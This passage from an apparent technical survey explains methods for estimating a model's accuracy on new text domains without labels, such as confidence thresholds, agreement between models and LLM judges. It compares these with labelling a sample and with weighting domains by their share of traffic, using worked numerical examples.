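| Fall in the model's confidence | 2.85 | 8.86 | 0.89 | 2.88 |
| Reverse classification | 2.88 | 7.17 | 1.08 | 3.63 |

In reverse classification, the model labels the target texts, and a second model learns from those labels. The second model's accuracy on labelled source text indicates how much accuracy the first model lost on the target texts.

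The best method cut the average estimation error by 59% for sentiment but only 16% for tagging. The tagging errors look smaller because the drops in accuracy varied little, so predicting the average drop was already off by only about a point.

The last column shows where the domain classifier fails. Elsahar and Gallé added a tag to the start of every review to mark it as source or target. The tags were unrelated to sentiment but made the domains trivial to tell apart, and the proxy A-distance then predicted the loss no better than the average drop did. Using the model's internal vectors helped only with deeper models, which seemed to learn to ignore the tag. Natural differences can have the same effect. A simple classifier could tell SST, IMDb and Yelp apart almost perfectly, yet RoBERTa lost less than 4 points on average between them.

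The sentiment test was also favourable because Elsahar and Gallé applied the same labelling rule to every domain, with one to three stars negative and four or five positive. Developers can't count on the labelling rule staying the same in deployment.

### Measures of drift when losses are small

Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, estimated a model's accuracy on a target domain using labels only from the source domain. They measured how much each text differed from the training data in vocabulary, grammatical structure and use of familiar words. They then fitted a formula on source texts that used these measures to predict whether the model would label a text correctly. Finally, they applied the formula to target texts and averaged the predicted probabilities.

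They tested RoBERTa on Amazon reviews from 43 product categories and from the years 2001 to 2015, and on MultiNLI, where the training data came from a single genre. Accuracy outside the training domain changed little on average. The typical errors in the table are root mean square errors in points, calculated from the published figures.

| Kind of shift | Average change in accuracy | Standard deviation | Typical error if predicting no change | Typical error with the three drift measures |
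|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product category | −1.04 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Year | −0.20 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| MultiNLI genre | −1.83 | 2.91 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Across years, a developer who assumed no loss would have been off by only about 0.6 points, so the drift measures had little room to improve on that estimate. They helped most across product categories. Results across genres varied more, and some models were more accurate on a new genre than on their own, such as when models trained on fiction were tested on government documents.

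Chang and colleagues also found that a method can be good at spotting likely mistakes but bad at estimating accuracy. They measured how far each text was from the training texts, using the fine-tuned model's internal vectors. Across product categories, these distances ranked a correctly labelled text as safer than a mislabelled one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the three drift measures. But accuracy estimates based on the distances were worse than those from the drift measures on all three kinds of shift, and across years and genres they were worse than assuming no loss. A company could use such distances to choose messages for human review, but not to forecast the number of errors.

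Simpler measures compare only word frequencies. Calderon and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two collections use every word equally often and grows the more their word frequencies differ. The table shows its average rank correlation with the two drops. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger divergence always went with a larger drop.

| Models and task | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
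|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, sentiment | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned, natural language inference | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Few-shot, sentiment | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Few-shot, natural language inference | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The source drop, which is the fall from the benchmark score, depends partly on how hard the target text is, and word frequencies reflect that difficulty poorly. For fine-tuned inference models, the difference in difficulty between the domains had a correlation of 0.91 with the source drop. Word frequencies predict the target drop better than the source drop. Their link with the target drop is stronger for sentiment, probably because sentiment often depends on particular words.

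### Confidence thresholds

Classifiers usually give a probability for each label, and the probability of the chosen label is a measure of confidence. Taking the average confidence as an estimate of accuracy works only if the model's confidence is right on average in the new domain. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that tolerates some overconfidence:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source texts that it wasn't trained on. Suppose it is 90%.
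2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those texts exceed, perhaps 0.97.
3. Count how many unlabelled target texts exceed the same level. If 82% do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The method assumes that the same threshold works in both domains, meaning that in each one, the number of errors above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it.

The threshold method's estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points on reviews by new Amazon customers, compared with 2.4 for average confidence adjusted for overconfidence. For online comments labelled toxic or harmless, the errors were 7.1 and 11.0 points respectively. The threshold method did worst on photographs of unfamiliar types of object within familiar categories, where the better of its two versions was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points.

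The method fails when a model assigns high confidence to wrong predictions, as did the detector of AI-written text that Shen and colleagues tested on new domains. With a threshold of 95% confidence, the method would have estimated the detector's accuracy at 99.4%, but the actual figure was about 69%.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two models and measure how often they disagree, since frequent disagreement suggests low accuracy. But disagreement can understate the error rate, because models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs agreed on 93% of MultiNLI pairs, although each run got only about 84% right. When Garg and colleagues used disagreement directly as an estimate of the error rate, the estimate was off by 17.9 points on the Amazon reviews.

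Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a less direct way to use agreement. It builds on the finding that models' in-domain and out-of-domain accuracies often lie close to a line after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹. Agreement between pairs of neural networks tended to follow almost the same line, and finding that line requires no target labels:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on source text and on unlabelled target text.
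2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
3. Put a model's labelled source accuracy into the same formula in place of source agreement.

Suppose model pairs that agree on 95% of source texts agree on 87% of target texts, and model pairs that agree on 85% of source texts agree on 74% of target texts. The line then has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.2. A model with 90% source accuracy has a transformed score of 1.28, so its predicted target score is 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2 = 0.82, or about 79.5% accuracy.

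A refined version of this method had an average error of at most 2.1 points on seven of the eight image datasets where the accuracies fitted a line closely, and 3.9 points on the eighth. The error was about 5 points on tissue images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new cameras, where the accuracies didn't fit a line closely. Developers can get some warning of these larger errors, because agreement didn't follow a line on those datasets either. They also don't need to train many separate models, since saved copies from different stages of one training run worked nearly as well.

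The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for linear models or random forests. Most of the evidence comes from images, so how well the method works on text is less certain. The method could also miss a loss caused by a shortcut that all the models share. On HANS's misleading passive sentences, every one of the 100 BERT runs got at least 96% wrong, so any two of them must have agreed on the same wrong answer for at least 92%.

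### Estimating the accuracy of language models

These estimators were designed mainly for classifiers. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) adapted the idea to language models that write out their answers. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). They measured how spread out these probabilities were at each step, summarised the measurements for each answer, and trained a small classifier to predict from the summary whether the answer was correct. They then estimated accuracy by averaging the classifier's predictions over a set of questions.

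They tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. When the labelled training data came from an easy and a very hard benchmark, the estimates for the other eight were off by an average of 3 points for Phi-3.5-Mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. When it came from two benchmarks of medium difficulty, the average error ranged from 9 to 19 points across the models. Garg and colleagues' simpler threshold method, applied to the highest uncertainty in each answer, did equally well with the first pair of benchmarks and better overall. In a test on chat conversations, where another language model scored the answers, the estimates tracked the scores for only four of the nine models.

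A language model can also check another model's answers. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, gave language models examples of a classifier's correct and incorrect answers, then asked them to predict its errors on new texts. They used these predictions to rank 15 US cities by how accurately the classifier recognised offensive tweets, and 15 Amazon categories by how accurately it recognised sentiment. These rankings matched the true ones better than rankings based on drift did. The error-based rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed more between domains, so they are least useful for comparing domains with similar accuracy.

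*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues for a second model more generally. Most label-free estimators take all their evidence from the model under test, whose outputs become less reliable when the domain changes. The paper therefore adds guidance from a large pretrained model. That model can make systematic mistakes too, but developers can correct for them if they know how often it does so. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 72% of answers in a new domain, then

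true accuracy = (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 70%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this kind of correction stays unbiased when accuracy differs between the labelled data and the new data, whereas most existing estimators become biased. The correction still requires the judge to accept correct and wrong answers at the same rates as on the labelled data. If the judge accepts more of the wrong answers on legal text, say half, the true accuracy there is only (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 55%.

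Some shifts can't be detected from the text. For example, a change in who writes reviews can change the correct star rating for the same wording. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that existing methods account only for shifts that a model can detect from the words.

### Labelling a sample

Labelling some target text avoids these assumptions. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that a modest number of fresh labelled examples is enough for any distribution, and that unlabelled data can't remove the need for labels. The number needed depends on the precision required, not on how far the new domain is from the old one.

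The table gives the 95% margin of error for a model with 85% accuracy on a simple random sample. The labelling times are illustrative and based on three people each spending 30 seconds on every text.

| Labelled texts | Margin of error | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 points | 2.5 hours |
| 200 | ±4.9 points | 5 hours |
| 500 | ±3.1 points | 12.5 hours |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | 25 hours |
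| 5,000 | ±1.0 points | 125 hours |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, so the first few hundred reduce it the most. Label-free methods can be judged by how many labelled texts would give an equally accurate estimate. At 85% accuracy, a random sample of about 175 texts has an average error of 2.15 points, the same as Elsahar and Gallé's best sentiment estimates. A sample of only 16 would match the 7.1-point average error on the online comments. This comparison slightly understates the accuracy of the sentiment estimates, because Elsahar and Gallé checked them against test sets of 1,000 reviews, which have sampling errors of their own.

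The margins of error hold only if every text had the same chance of selection. Suppose a model classifies 90% of ordinary messages and 65% of complaints correctly, and complaints make up a fifth of all messages, so its true accuracy is 85%. If staff save complaints more often, and half of the labelled sample consists of complaints, the measured accuracy will be about 77.5%. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would stay near 77.5%. If the developer knows the true share of complaints, weighting the scores for ordinary messages and complaints by 80% and 20% brings the estimate back to 85%.

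Wrong labels also distort the result. If annotators mislabel 5% of texts at random in a two-label task, a model with 85% accuracy will appear to score 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 5% = 81.5%. Having several people label each text reduces this error but raises the cost, especially for contracts or medical notes that only specialists can judge. Labeling also has to be repeated, because a sample from January may not represent the messages that arrive in June. Label-free estimates can help by showing when the model's confidence has fallen or which domain to label next.

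### Weighting domains by their share of traffic

A deployed model usually receives text from several domains at once, so its overall accuracy depends on how much comes from each. Suppose 60% of a model's traffic comes from a domain where it is 95% accurate, 30% from one where it is 88% accurate, and 10% from one where it is 70% accurate. Its overall accuracy is

0.60 × 95% + 0.30 × 88% + 0.10 × 70% = 90.4%.

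The unweighted average of the three scores is 84.3%, which is the expected accuracy on a text if each domain is equally likely. The expected accuracy on a text picked at random from the traffic is 90.4%. Research papers usually report the unweighted average, for instance in a leave-one-domain-out test. It is a reasonable summary when nobody knows which domains a model will be used on, but it doesn't predict the number of errors in a particular deployment.

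Weighted accuracy changes with the mix of traffic, even when the model stays the same. If the hardest domain grew to 40% of traffic and the easiest shrank to 30%, weighted accuracy would fall to 82.9%. It can also hide poor accuracy for a small group. In the original mix, the hardest domain accounts for a tenth of the texts but almost a third of the errors.

The precision of the estimate for each domain depends on how the developer divides the labelling. A random sample of 600 texts from this traffic would estimate overall accuracy to within 2.4 points, but only about 60 of the texts would come from the hardest domain, where the margin would be 11.6 points. Labelling 200 texts from each domain and weighting the results by each domain's share of traffic would cut the hardest domain's margin to 6.4 points and leave the overall margin nearly unchanged, at 2.3 points.

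Some traffic may come from sources that nobody has sampled. If these sources supply 5% of texts and the model is 90.4% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy must be between 85.9% (if it gets all the texts from unsampled sources wrong) and 90.9% (if it gets them all right). Narrowing that range requires labels from those sources or an assumption about them.
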